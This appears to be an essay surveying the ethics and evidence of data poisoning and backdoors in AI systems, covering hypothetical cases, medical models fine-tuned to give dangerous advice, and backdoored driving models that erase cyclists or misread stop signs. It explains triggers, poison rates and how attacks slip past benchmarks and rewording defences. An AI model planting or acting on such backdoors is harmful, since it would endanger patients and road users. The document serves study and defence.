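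McCarthy thinks every risk infringes a right, but that good reasons can outweigh the infringement. He adds that roulette is worse than everyday risks because the player intends to endanger someone. Smith replies with the example of a man whose toaster is broken. The man agrees to play the 100,000-revolver game on a sleeper because a third party offers him toast for it. He only wants the toast and has no wish to endanger anybody, but this hardly improves what he does. The same goes for a poisoner who plants a dangerous backdoor just to see if it can be done.

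Smith's solution is to recognise a second kind of risk, which depends on how normal the harm would be rather than how probable it is. A harm is abnormal if it would need a special explanation. If making toast killed a neighbour, people would look for one, such as faulty wiring or a gas leak. If roulette killed the sleeper, the death would need no special explanation, however many revolvers there were, because the bullet had to be in one of the chambers.

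The formal version ranks possible worlds by how abnormal they are, starting with 0 for the most normal. The abnormality of a harm is the rank of the most normal worlds in which the action causes it, minus the rank of the most normal worlds in which the action takes place. This number is 0 for roulette and high for toast. Smith proposes that we have a right against actions for which it falls below some threshold. This also solves the river problem, because if it would be normal for somebody downstream to be harmed, there must be at least one particular person whose being harmed would be normal.

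Smith does not discuss AI, but the risk a backdoor poses depends on its trigger. There are about 95 quadrillion strings of twelve letters, so an engineer would practically never type the right one by accident, and it would need a special explanation if it happened. The accidental risk is therefore low on both measures. But the stranger knew the string and could have slipped it into a document that an engineer would paste into the assistant. The overdose would then have needed no special explanation, because the backdoor was designed to cause it.

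Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022), in *Dominating Risk Impositions*, offer another account of the wrong, which fits a poisoner who keeps the trigger to himself. They draw on a political tradition that considers people unfree if they live at someone else's mercy. An enslaved person with a kind master may be able to do as he likes, but only as long as the master allows it. Maheshwari and Nyholm apply this idea to people with unchecked power to put others at risk. One of their examples is a janitor at Citigroup who was not warned in 2020 that she might be exposed to the coronavirus at work. She did not catch it, but her safety had depended on people who could ignore her interests.

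The water company's customers were in a similar position for five years. They were safe because the stranger did not use the trigger, perhaps out of mercy or because he forgot. If he had died the day after planting it, his power over them would have ended, and only the tiny risk of an accident would have remained.

Even in that version of the case, the stranger acted wrongly. The encyclopedia's entry on risk suggests that we may expose people to risk as part of a fair exchange that works to their advantage. Drivers endanger one another, but each gets to drive. The customers got nothing in return for the backdoor, so even a very small risk to them was unjustified. This seems to me the simplest reply to the objection, because we don't have to settle how small a risk must be before it stops mattering.

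### Tricking people and using them

The argument from deception does not depend on the odds. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes several rival definitions of manipulation. One influential view defines it as hidden influence, which affects people in a way they are not aware of and could not easily notice. Another treats it as a kind of trickery. *Manipulative Actions*, a 1996 paper by the philosopher Robert Noggle, defines it as trying to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief, for example, falls short if it is false.

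The stranger's treatment of the developer fits both definitions. The developer mistook the poisoned samples for ordinary documents, trained a model on them and sold it in good faith. By then the stranger had already deceived the developer, even if no one ever typed the trigger.

It is less clear that the stranger deceived the engineers, who got correct answers for five years. Their only relevant false belief was that nobody had tampered with the assistant, and that came from the developer. Still, the stranger had made the developer's honest assurance false, and he needed people to keep believing it.

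A poisoner who disguises his pages as ordinary text is not excused by the fact that he never told the developer anything, or that he just put the pages on the web and the developer took them without asking. That would be a fair defence for someone whose honest page happened to confuse a model. A website that openly warned visitors about deliberate errors in its pages would be a harder case, since anyone who looked would know.

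A poisoner might also argue that no training data is neutral, so one more influence makes no moral difference. The encyclopedia's entry on manipulation answers a similar defence of "nudges" (subtle ways of steering people's choices) with an analogy. Passengers on a packed underground train cannot help bumping into one another, but that does not entitle a man on his way to a job interview to bump a rival candidate out of the door just before it closes.

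The argument from use goes back to Immanuel Kant, who held that we must never treat people merely as means. *Treating Persons as Means*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that using people is often harmless. Bus passengers, for example, use the driver to get across town. On one account, we use someone if we intentionally do something to or with them to achieve our own end, and intend their presence or participation to help. By this test, the stranger used the developer, because he relied on the developer's computers and reputation to get the backdoor into the waterworks. He endangered the water company's customers but did not use them. The argument from use therefore explains why he wronged the developer, but we need the argument from risk to explain why he wronged the customers.

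The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that such use is wrong because the other person cannot consent if deception or force has removed their chance to refuse. Critics give the example of a surprise party. To keep it secret from your wife, you lie to her sister about where you will be that afternoon. The sister cannot agree to a lie she does not know about, but hardly anyone would say that you wronged her. Some philosophers therefore ask whether the other person could share your goal without giving up goals of their own. The sister presumably could. The stranger fails both tests, because the developer had no chance to refuse the chlorine backdoor and could not want it while also wanting to sell a safe product.

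### Secretly making a model fairer

Tampering with a model to improve it can pass the test of shared goals but fail the test of consent. Suppose an apprenticeship scheme ranks applicants with a model that marks down deaf people because few of them appear in the records of past apprentices used to train it. Without telling anyone, a technician at the firm that supplies the data adds 400 invented records of deaf apprentices who did well. After retraining, the model gives deaf and hearing applicants of equal ability the same rank.

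Her method has respectable precedents. "Antidote data" is extra training data that makes a recommendation system's output fairer without any change to the algorithm. "Protective optimisation technologies" are tools that people outside a company use to counteract the harm its system does, whether or not the company cooperates. An operator who adds antidote data to their own system is not poisoning it. The technician, however, acts without the knowledge of the people who run the scheme, although she is arguably serving their purposes if they really want the best apprentices.

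The argument from harm is the easiest for her to answer. Deaf applicants gain, and the hearing applicants who lose places would have won them only because of the model's error. The argument from risk is harder to answer, because she cannot test the finished model. Her invented records might make it overrate weak deaf candidates or mark down some other group, and nobody at the scheme would know where to look for the cause.

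Whether she manipulates anyone depends on the definition. She secretly influences the scheme, but some philosophers hold that manipulation has to make the target's reasoning worse, and the scheme's staff now choose from a better list. She may also be using the staff, since they could not consent to what she did, though they could well share her goal.

We can test whether the secrecy or the outcome matters more by changing one at a time. Suppose the technician had openly offered the invented records, marked as invented, and the scheme had accepted them. The model would be the same, but the staff would have no complaint about her, so the outcome cannot explain the difference between the two cases. Now suppose she acts secretly and the model starts to reject blind applicants. She may owe those applicants something, but what she did and what she knew at the time are unchanged. As with the managers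 of the bridge, we should not judge her decision less harshly if she is lucky and no harm follows.

The main wrong is overruling the people whose decision it was, and the technician could do that openly, by announcing what she had done and refusing to undo it when the scheme objected. A cafeteria manager who puts the fruit at eye level may or may not be manipulating customers, but arranging the food is at least the manager's job. A stranger who broke in at night to move the fruit would also have to justify taking over that job. Secrecy matters mainly because it stops other people from objecting, checking the work and correcting mistakes. It would equally shield changes made by the next technician, who might have a very different idea of fairness.

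This makes covert correction wrong in one respect, but good reasons may outweigh that. The technician's case would be much stronger if she had reported the bias and been ignored. It would also be stronger if she had added real records that somebody had left out, since the scheme's data would then contain no false records. Whether she was justified depends partly on the benefits she could reasonably expect, and the same question arises when people poison data as a protest.

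### Planting samples for research

Researchers who want to prove that a dataset is vulnerable have good intentions too. The most convincing proof would be to plant poisoned samples in a live public dataset and wait for developers to train on them. But they could not recall copies already downloaded, and they would be tricking and using developers much as an attacker does.

Gyevnár and colleagues, whose July 2026 experiment fed false datasets to AI research agents, avoided this by releasing nothing on the open web. They had the agents search through a tool that altered the replies from the four real platforms hosting the data, so that the private collections looked public. They also described the false claims only in outline, to avoid spreading them by accident.

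The researchers did use pseudonymous accounts, because an agent might trust a dataset more if it could tell that researchers were behind it. This was a small deception of the platforms as well as the agents, and in their remarks on ethics the researchers do not say whether they asked the platforms first. It is hard to see whom it could have hurt, since no outsider could come across the data.

The precautions made the experiment somewhat less realistic. Gyevnár and colleagues told the agents to use the team's tool before searching the wider web, which may have affected how often the agents found the false data. When the researchers checked some runs without this instruction, the agents still looked for datasets with their ordinary tools. The researchers consider private collections the only ethical way to test such an attack under realistic conditions.

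Researchers don't always need to poison a real dataset to show that an attacker could. Carlini and colleagues showed that they could get into one by buying domains it drew on, from which they served only error messages, and they tested the effect of poison separately on their own copy of the data. Researchers who can do the same have little excuse for planting poison in a public dataset.

The case changes if the people who run the dataset agree to a test. They can consent without knowing when it will come, as companies do when they hire someone to try to break into their networks. But they cannot consent for everyone who downloads the data. Researchers should therefore plant only samples that would be harmless even if a copy were never removed, such as a meaningless made-up word, and should tell users about them afterwards.

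### Publishing a working attack

The argument from risk also applies to publishing research on poisoning, because the people a copycat might hurt have not agreed to that risk. Anthropic acknowledged this danger when it announced in October 2025 that 250 documents could plant a simple backdoor, but gave several reasons for publishing anyway. It said that defenders should not be caught out by an attack they had thought impossible, and that they need to know their methods must work against a small, fixed number of poisoned documents. It also argued that poisoning somewhat favours the defence, because the attacker has to choose the poisoned samples before the defender inspects the data and the trained model. Finally, it said the result was of limited use to attackers, because their main obstacle was still getting access to the training data.

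The first of these reasons is the strongest, since developers who believe that attackers need millions of documents will not look for an attack that uses 250. The point about who moves first is weaker, because moving second helps only if the defender can recognise what the attacker has done, and backdoors are hard to find. The point about access is also weaker now that Graf and colleagues have shown that planted text can get through realistic filtering.

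Publication can still be fair to the people it endangers if they also benefit from better defences, which the chlorine backdoor's potential victims never did. Its fairness depends partly on what the researchers release. Anthropic described its poisoned documents in enough detail for others to repeat the experiment, but the backdoor only made a model produce gibberish. Gyevnár and colleagues made datasets that could mislead people without modification. They published their prompts and their method of checking data for tampering, but other researchers must request a password to access the datasets and the code for poisoning them.

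## Harm to patients

A poisoned medical system harms patients when it overlooks an illness, or when someone acts on its bad advice. There appears to be no documented case of such harm. The evidence comes from experiments, some of which used real patients' records, and from simple calculations of how many patients a hospital could fail without noticing.

### How 40 missed cancers disappear into an average

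Suppose a hospital network uses an AI system to read 100,000 scans a year, of which 1,000 show cancer. The system normally detects 90% of these cancers. An attacker has poisoned its training data so that it detects only 50% of the cancers in one group of patients. The group accounts for 10% of the scans and has the same cancer rate as everyone else.

The group has 100 cancers a year. A clean system would find 90 of them, but the poisoned one finds 50, so it misses 40 more. It still finds 810 of the 900 cancers among the other patients, so overall detection falls only from 90% to 86%. If the network measures accuracy over all scans, including the healthy ones, accuracy falls by 0.04 percentage points.

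A routine test could easily miss this. If the network checks the system on scans with 100 known cancers, the poisoned system will probably find about 86. A clean system would find 86 or fewer about one time in eight by chance. Results for the targeted group are much more revealing. That group has about ten of the 100 cancers, and a clean system would find five or fewer of them only about once in 600 tests. But someone has to think of checking that group, and the attacker could have chosen any combination of age, sex and medical history. A tester who checks hundreds of combinations will also get some false alarms.

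*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar attack on a model that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. The researchers used a public set of 26,684 X-rays and targeted 17 patient groups, defined by sex, age or both, one at a time. In each attack, they relabelled between 5% and 100% of the group's pneumonia images as showing nothing wrong, without altering the images.

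The researchers measured the false negative rate, the share of patients with pneumonia whom the model passed as healthy. They then fitted a curve to the gap between the targeted group's rate and the overall rate:

gap = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + νr))

Here r is the share of labels changed, and α and ν are constants fitted to the results. A higher ν means the gap widens faster as the attacker changes more labels. Among the age groups, ν was highest for patients under 20 (3.85) and lowest for those aged 40 to 60 (0.94). The damage sometimes spread to similar patients. For example, an attack on people aged 60 to 80 also made the model worse for those aged 40 to 60.

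The bias carried over to X-rays from two other collections. When the researchers targeted patients aged 60 to 80, ν was 2.54 on the original collection and 2.45 and 2.41 on the others. The attack on patients under 20 did not carry over, because the other collections contained no children. A hospital that tested the model only on adults therefore could not detect its failures on children.

Kulkarni and colleagues overstate the case when they call such attacks undetectable. They themselves recommend checking results by group, and an attack on a large group would also show up in the average. If women were half the patients, a 40-point fall in their detection rate would lower the overall rate by 20 points. Even a check by group can fail, though, if the test labels come from the same poisoned source as the training labels. Sick patients would then be labelled healthy in the test data, and the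 model's failure to detect them would count as correct.

### Medical falsehoods in a language model

Language models can learn false medical information from articles that look ordinary. Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular public collection of training text (*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, 2025). About 27% of the medical concepts in The Pile came from unmoderated web sources, according to a summary of the study by Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, 2025).

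The team chose 60 topics from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, and attacked half of them. A chatbot wrote 5,000 fake articles on each of these 30 topics, such as a made-up study showing that surgeons can safely open a patient's skull without anaesthesia. The team then trained small language models with 1.3 billion parameters from scratch, replacing 0.5% or 1% of the training text with fake articles. The poisoned models produced more harmful text about the targeted topics and, as TechSpot reported, about other medical subjects too.

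The team next looked for the smallest amount of misinformation that would have an effect, using false articles about vaccines and a model with 4 billion parameters. It found a statistically significant effect when misinformation made up 0.001% of the training text, or one million of 100 billion tokens. This took 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to generate.

Reports differ on how much harm this did. Tangermann, in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*, quotes the paper as finding "a 4.8 percent increase in harmful content", while TechSpot gives the total share of answers that contained incorrect information, which was over 7%. The 4.8% is probably in percentage points, meaning about five more harmful passages in every 100. Human reviewers judged only hundreds of passages, which is usually too few to detect a relative increase of 4.8%, such as from 10% to 10.5%.

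The evidence for an effect at this lowest dose is fairly weak. The physician Carew gives the P value as 0.038, so if the poison did nothing, a difference at least this large would turn up about 4% of the time. The researchers also poisoned only small models they had trained themselves, although a statement from their hospital, NYU Langone, gives the impression that they attacked GPT-4 and Llama 2.

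The researchers estimated that poisoning 0.001% of Llama 2's 2 trillion training tokens would take about 40,000 articles and cost under $100. This assumes that the attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the training data. Souly and colleagues later found that a fixed number of poisoned documents is enough, but their finding may not apply here, because a false claim about vaccines, unlike the trigger in their study, has to compete with a great deal of accurate text.

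The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on five standard medical benchmarks. This may be partly because models this small already do poorly on questions from doctors' licensing exams, so their scores have little room to fall. The fine-tuning experiment described below used more capable models, which provide a better test.

### A check that catches 91.9% of harmful text

Alber and colleagues also built a program to screen a model's answers. It breaks each answer into simple claims and looks them up in a knowledge graph, a database of 416,302 links between 21,706 medical concepts. If a model wrote that aspirin treats bleeding in the brain, the program would flag the claim because the graph contains no such link.

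The check caught 91.9% of harmful passages, but the supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* shows that only 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful and that its overall accuracy was 78.1%. These figures imply that about 71% of the test passages were harmful and that the check wrongly flagged more than half of the harmless ones.

A model in ordinary use would produce far fewer harmful passages than that. If 5% were harmful and the check performed as it did in the test, only about 8% of its warnings would be right. Doctors who saw a dozen false alarms for every real one would soon stop reading the warnings. The check is still evidence that a fixed source of medical knowledge can expose errors that benchmarks miss, but it would need to raise far fewer false alarms to be useful in a clinic.

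Three simpler remedies did not significantly reduce the harm. The researchers tried telling a poisoned model to follow the best medical evidence, giving it relevant research abstracts, and fine-tuning it on 16,407 medical questions and answers. They describe these tests as rudimentary. Their models had not been trained to follow instructions the way commercial chatbots are, so the first two remedies might work better on a finished product.

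### Fine-tuning a model to give bad advice

In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) poisoned the later stage of training. They used notes on 1,200 real patients from a hospital's critical care units, 1,000 for training and 200 for testing. For each patient they produced normal and harmful answers to three questions: whether to recommend a COVID-19 vaccine, which drugs to prescribe and which tests to order.

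The harmful answers advised against the vaccine, prescribed a dangerous combination of drugs or ordered many unnecessary scans. The table shows how often two of the models made each recommendation to the test patients after fine-tuning on clean or poisoned samples.

| Recommendation | GPT-4o, clean | GPT-4o, poisoned | Llama-3.3 70B, clean | Llama-3.3 70B, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 vaccine | 99.5% | 20.4% | 100% | 12.9% |
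| Dangerous drug combination | 0.5% | 60.2% | 5.5% | 94.5% |
| Ultrasound | 49.5% | 97.0% | 36.3% | 100% |
| CT scan | 75.0% | 92.0% | 73.6% | 97.0% |
| X-ray | 71.5% | 98.0% | 87.6% | 100% |
| MRI scan | 45.5% | 97.0% | 46.8% | 98.0% |

Some of the altered models' advice could have injured people. The models recommended ibuprofen for patients with kidney disease and MRI scans for unconscious patients with pacemakers. They also gave plausible reasons for their advice, which makes the errors hard for a non-specialist to spot.

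Benchmark scores were a poor indicator that GPT-4o had been poisoned. The version with poisoned drug advice got 80.2% on one set of medical exam questions, compared with 80.8% for the clean version. The largest drop for the version that advised against vaccines was from 73.6% to 69.9%, which is more than chance would easily explain. But a hospital would notice this drop only if it had a clean copy of the same model, which a hospital that buys a finished model doesn't have.

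Comparing the model with others on the market would not help much. Before any fine-tuning, GPT-4 recommended the vaccine to every test patient, while one version of Llama 2 recommended it to only 8%. A hospital that saw a low rate could not tell whether someone had tampered with the model or it was unusually cautious.

This attack required poisoning a large share of the fine-tuning samples. Its success rose with that share, and for some tasks it was still rising when all the samples were poisoned. The experiment is therefore a better model of a dishonest supplier, who controls the whole fine-tuning set, than of a stranger who slips in a few records. Yang and colleagues suggest that drug companies or healthcare providers might have a motive. For instance, a company that sells scans would profit from a model that orders too many.

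One possible defence is to reword the question and see whether the answer changes. This lowered the attack's success rate on GPT-4o by an average of 43 percentage points, but by only about 10 points when the poisoned training data included reworded questions. An attacker who expects the defence can therefore largely defeat it.

The models tested date from 2023 and 2024, and later models may behave differently. But within the experiment, the newer models were no safer than the older ones, and Llama 3.3 was easier to corrupt than the Llama 2 models.

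### Insiders and slow discovery

Hospital staff could alter an AI system's training data during their normal work, without breaking into anything. Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, point out that radiology technicians, laboratory workers, records staff and research coordinators all handle data that may later train an AI system.

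The analysis uses threat modelling, which means working out how an attack might happen before one does. It draws on 41 earlier studies to construct eight scenarios. In one, an insider plants about 250 images among a million so that a model overlooks pneumonia in certain patients. Others involve a language model that favours particular drugs, a system that helps allocate donor organs, and a supplier whose poisoned model spreads to between 50 and 200 institutions. The researchers state that none of these scenarios has happened.

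They also rate their confidence in each scenario, with five rated medium and three low. None gets a high rating, which would require direct support from experiments relevant to healthcare. Much of the underlying evidence comes from standard datasets of everyday images and text.

The claim that 100 to 500 poisoned samples are enough, however large the dataset, needs caution because it rests partly on the gibberish backdoor that Souly and colleagues tested. An insider who wants a model to overlook pneumonia in one age group needs enough mislabelled images to outweigh the correctly labelled images of the same kind of patient. In the X-ray experiment, the damage grew with the share of labels that the researchers changed. The results of the fine-tuning experiment also depended on the share of poisoned samples, so neither experiment shows that 250 poisoned images in a million would be enough.

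Abtahi and colleagues estimate that hospitals would commonly take 6 to 12 months to discover an attack, and sometimes years, partly because privacy rules make it harder to compare patients' records and partly because a deliberate attack can look like ordinary bias. They expect the organ allocation attack to stay hidden for 3 to 5 years, because the United States has only about 40,000 transplants a year and it takes years to see how well the recipients do. These figures are expert judgments, since nobody has a real attack to measure.

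By these estimates, a delay of 6 to 12 months in the scan example would mean 20 to 40 more missed cancers. If a supplier had sold the same poisoned system to 50 networks of that size, together they would miss 2,000 more cancers a year, but each network would see only its own 40. Some patients would be diagnosed at a later scan, but by then their cancers might be harder to treat.

Researchers sometimes write as if the harm had already begun. Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, say that the clinical stakes "are not theoretical", but they support this with the experiment on The Pile, which involved no patients. Other cyberattacks have disrupted care. *Understanding the Risks and Benefits of Implementing AI-Enabled Remote Patient Monitoring Systems* cites the ransomware attacks on healthcare facilities in recent years.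 Ransomware attackers reveal the attack because they want money, whereas a poisoner usually wants to stay hidden. The lack of known cases of harm from poisoning is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it would be for ransomware, though it is not evidence that undiscovered cases exist.

### When a poisoned system helps most patients

Doctors have a duty not to harm their patients. The poisoner in the scan example clearly does harm, but the hospital's position is more complicated, because its patients as a whole might be better off with the poisoned system than with no system at all.

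Suppose the network's radiologists, working alone, would find 80% of cancers in every group, or 800 a year, while the poisoned system finds 860. The system finds 90 more cancers among most patients but 30 fewer in the targeted group, where it finds 50 and the radiologists would have found 80. The hospital could still honestly report that AI had found 60 more cancers overall.

Someone who cares only about the total benefit to patients might keep the system if there were no alternative. A doctor would find this hard to defend, because doctors have a duty to each patient, and finding other people's tumours does not help a woman whose tumour the system missed. In practice, the hospital would rarely face this choice. Once it knew about the problem, it could have radiologists read the targeted group's scans and keep using the system for everyone else while it looked for a replacement.

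The duty to avoid harm therefore requires the hospital to look for such problems, since it cannot act on one it doesn't know about. An average accuracy score is not enough to reveal them. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper from a surgeons' society, gives the example of a system that identifies events during surgery with 98% accuracy but misses bleeding hidden by smoke. A hospital should find out which cases a system gets wrong before relying on it.

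Hospitals cannot check everything, and patients also die when a check delays a useful system for a year. In the example, a clean system would find 100 more cancers a year than the radiologists alone. It is reasonable to expect checks in proportion to the danger. A program that drafts appointment letters needs fewer checks than one that selects which scans a doctor will see.

### Consent when the doctor doesn't know

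Informed consent means that a patient agrees to treatment after learning what a reasonable person would want to know about it. A doctor cannot tell a patient about data poisoning that the doctor has no way of discovering.

Consent covers only certain risks. A patient who agrees to an injection accepts that it may cause a rash, but not that a stranger has put something else in the vial. Similarly, a patient who lets an AI system read her scan accepts that it sometimes makes mistakes, but not that someone has trained it to overlook people like her. Her consent does not excuse the poisoner, even though the doctor who asked for it did nothing dishonest.

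Poisoning also makes consent less useful to patients. One purpose of consent is to let people refuse what is bad for them. In the scan example, patients in the targeted group would have the most reason to insist on a radiologist, who would find 80% of their cancers, while the poisoned system would find 50%. But nothing they are told would give them a reason to refuse the system.

The case for doctors warning every patient that the system might be poisoned is that the possibility is real and patients cannot discover it for themselves. However, doctors do not normally warn patients that a drug might be counterfeit. A patient can do little with a warning about a remote danger of unknown size, and it might frighten some people away from a system that would have found their cancer. A hospital could also misuse the warning by treating a patient's signature as permission to skip its own checks.

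Patients would benefit more from being told that an AI system is involved, what it decides, and whether a person will also look at the scan. World Health Organization guidance, as summarised by Artsi and colleagues, calls for truthful communication with patients and disclosure of AI use. Patients who know this can ask for a human reading without having to judge how likely sabotage is.

The hospital's obligations change if a supplier reports that someone tampered with the training data, or if the hospital finds an unexplained gap in accuracy for one group of patients. Its doctors then know of a specific risk. They should tell patients awaiting scans about the problem and offer them another reading. They should also contact earlier patients whose results may be wrong, since these patients may still have time to get treatment.

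### What "a doctor checks it" can catch

Hospitals often answer worries about medical AI by saying that a doctor makes the final decision, but how much this protects patients depends on what the doctor sees and when.

In the scan example, the poisoned system misses 40 more cancers in the targeted group than a clean one would. If radiologists look only at the scans the system flags, they catch none of these. If a radiologist instead reads every scan before seeing the system's answer, and finds 80% of all cancers and the same share of those the system misses, only 8 of the 40 go undetected. If she sees the system's "all clear" first and reads less carefully, she might find only 30% of the cancers it missed, leaving 28 undetected.

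A radiologist who reads scans independently can help detect this kind of poisoning, because a system that has learned to ignore a group of patients will miss even their obvious tumours. A clean system tends to miss faint or unusual cancers, which a person may miss too. A radiologist who keeps finding large tumours that the system overlooked in similar patients has good reason to raise the alarm. This safeguard depends on the hospital recording such disagreements and someone reviewing them.

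Artsi and colleagues describe the danger of automation bias, in which people who have had good experiences with a system stop questioning it. Targeted poisoning is well suited to exploiting this bias because the system works normally for most patients, so doctors come to trust it.

The evidence on how doctors use AI advice is mixed. In a randomised trial with 50 physicians that Artsi and colleagues discuss, a language model scored 90% when it diagnosed cases by itself, but doctors who could consult it were no more accurate than those who could not. Those with access tended to settle on a narrower list of possible diagnoses, which suggests that they relied on the model too much, but if they had copied its answers, their accuracy should have risen towards 90%. The trial used an unpoisoned model, so it cannot show how many bad recommendations doctors would have caught.

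An AI system's written advice is harder to check than its reading of a scan. A radiologist can look at the same image, but a doctor reading a well-argued case against a vaccine has to know the subject or look it up. Goh and colleagues expect tests of complex clinical reasoning to expose poisoned models more readily than exam questions do. That is plausible for models that make crude errors, but less certain for models like those in the fine-tuning experiment, which learned to justify their bad advice.

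A tool that does not depend on the model can help. Artsi and colleagues describe a comparison on real patients' medication lists in which established drug-checking software found 280 clinically relevant interactions and GPT-4 found only 80. Running every prescription through such software would give a hospital some protection against poisoned drug advice, even if the doctor found the model's explanation convincing, but it would not catch the model's failure to recommend a vaccine.

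Goh and colleagues also want a clinician to approve any high-impact action, such as a change to a patient's list of medicines, before an AI system carries it out. The clinician could then stop a dangerous prescription. This check would not catch a missed tumour, because a system that reports nothing wrong proposes no action to approve. To catch omissions, a hospital also has to send a radiologist some of the scans that the system reports as clear. A random 5% of these would include about two or three of the 50 cancers that the poisoned system misses in the targeted group each year. That would help few patients directly, and it might take more than a year for anyone to see a pattern.

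People who ask a chatbot about their symptoms at home have no doctor to check the answer. If the chatbot's training data contained planted falsehoods about vaccines, they would have to recognise any resulting error themselves, and many ask because they don't know the answer.

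## Risk to road users from poisoned driving systems

A backdoor in a driving system can injure someone who has never bought or used the product. In experiments, poisoned driving models have missed a cyclist, misplaced a lane and underestimated the size of a car. None of these experiments put a car with a poisoned model on a public road, and no publicly documented crash appears to have been traced to poisoned training data.

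### Which parts of a car learn from data

*SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) divides an automated vehicle's software into perception, planning and control. Perception turns readings from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) into a picture of the surroundings, including signs, lanes and people. Planning predicts how other road users will move and picks a path. Control turns the path into steering and braking.

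Perception depends heavily on models trained on examples. Cars also use trained models to predict how other road users will move, as *DTP-Attack* (2026) explains, and some experimental systems learn to choose actions from records of past driving. In newer designs, these stages are less distinct. A "world model" predicts the next moments of video, and a second model uses the prediction to plan a path. A vision-language model answers questions about the scene in words.

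Someone could poison the training data of each of these models. Developers use public collections of recorded drives, which an attacker could alter and republish. They also pay people, often at outside firms, to draw boxes around the pedestrians in video frames. A worker who leaves out the box whenever a pedestrian carries a red umbrella teaches the model to overlook such people.

Some companies collect recordings from cars already on the road. An outsider could stage strange scenes in front of those cars but usually couldn't control how the developer labels them. An attacker could do more by intercepting the recordings on their way to the developer, a route listed in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

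### The stop sign with a yellow note

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), the best-known driving experiment, used a dataset of 8,612 pictures of American traffic signs. The researchers added copies of stop signs with a small yellow square, a bomb or a flower pasted on, and labelled these copies as speed limit signs. The resulting models misread 90.3% of stop signs with the square, 94.2% with the bomb and 93.7% with the flower. Their average accuracy on unmarked signs was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for an unpoisoned model.

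The researchers then stuck a yellow note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The model classified it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. No car was involved, and they removed the note afterwards. They assumed a powerful attacker, such as a dishonest firm that trains the whole model for a customer.

Poisoning differs from evasion attacks, in which a sticker makes an untampered model misread a sign, though people often confuse the two. A poisoner has more freedom, because he can choose almost any mark and train the model to respond to it. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025), which tested untampered sign readers, the hardest change to achieve was making them read a stop sign as a speed limit sign, probably because the two look so different. The poisoned models of 2017 made that mistake more than 90% of the time.

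Most research on attacking automated cars concerns models that have not been tampered with. Of the 48 studies that Khan and colleagues reviewed, 41 manipulated sensor input, and they classed only three as data poisoning. A news story about a doctored stop sign is therefore usually not evidence about poisoning.

### Erasing a cyclist

In *BadDreamer*, Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026) poisoned an open-source world model that works from a car's front camera. Each training clip had four input frames and four frames for the model to predict. In 5% of the clips, the researchers pasted an oncoming delivery rider in yellow into only the input frames, so the model learned to predict that such riders vanish.

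In 86.2% of tests with the yellow rider, the model erased the rider and the planner then drove on when it should have slowed or stopped. A system trained on clean clips failed this way 12.5% of the time. The planner had learned only from clean data, so checking that data would have revealed nothing wrong. On ordinary scenes, the poisoned system predicted the car's path slightly better than the clean one.

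The damage extended beyond the chosen trigger. The system also erased a rider in blue and planned to drive on in 24.6% of tests, and did the same with a yellow bicycle in 31.4%. The paper gives no comparable rates for a clean system. The system planned paths only for recorded scenes, and no real or simulated car followed them.

### Tests with physical objects

In *MOBA*, Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues (2025) poisoned 15% of the training data for models that detect objects with lidar. Their trigger was a reflective plate disguised as a "Baby on Board" sign in a car's rear window. In about 500 outdoor recordings of a real car, the plate made three models detect the car as much smaller than it was. The average success rate was 92.7%, but this measures how far the car's detected outline shrank, which would not always cause a crash.

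In *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025), Liao, Cao and colleagues, some of whom work for the Chinese carmaker Changan, poisoned 10% of the training images for lane-detection models. In digital tests on one model, a patch of mud shifted the detected lanes sideways with a success rate of 74.2%. With traffic cones as the trigger, the success rate was 57% over 100 photographs taken on closed roads. Because the triggers differed, the gap does not show exactly how much less effective an attack is outside digital tests.

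### Weaker results for models that answer questions

Some high success rates are poor measures of danger on the road. In *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) combined two triggers, graffiti on a wall and a question put to the model in Chinese instead of English. Averaged over three levels of poisoning, the attack worked 86.7% of the time on a smaller model and 90.0% on a larger one. Graffiti alone worked only 30.0% and 11.7% of the time, respectively, while the change of language alone worked 85.0% and 95.0% of the time. Someone who could only add graffiti would therefore achieve little without also controlling the language of the car's questions. Every rate before averaging is a multiple of 5%, which suggests that each test may have used as few as 20 examples.

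Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving*, tried to slow a model's responses by training it to produce long, rambling answers whenever an image contained a faint reflection. They poisoned 10% of the images, but the attack's success rate ranged from 0% to 45.8%, depending on the model, the reflection and the wording. Both experiments were digital, and neither model controlled a vehicle.

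Researchers have also put a backdoor in the part of a driving system that chooses actions. In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025), the way nearby cars drove triggered the backdoor. The test ran in simulation, with 10% to 40% of the training data poisoned.

To poison 5% of a million clips, an attacker would need to control 50,000 of them. A dishonest labelling firm might manage that, but a stranger who contributes a few recordings could not.

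### What extra sensors and maps can catch

Carmakers fit several kinds of sensor partly so that one can make up for another's mistakes. If a camera system and a lidar system each miss one pedestrian in 1,000, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one pedestrian in a million. Poisoning can remove that independence, so that both systems miss the same pedestrian more often.

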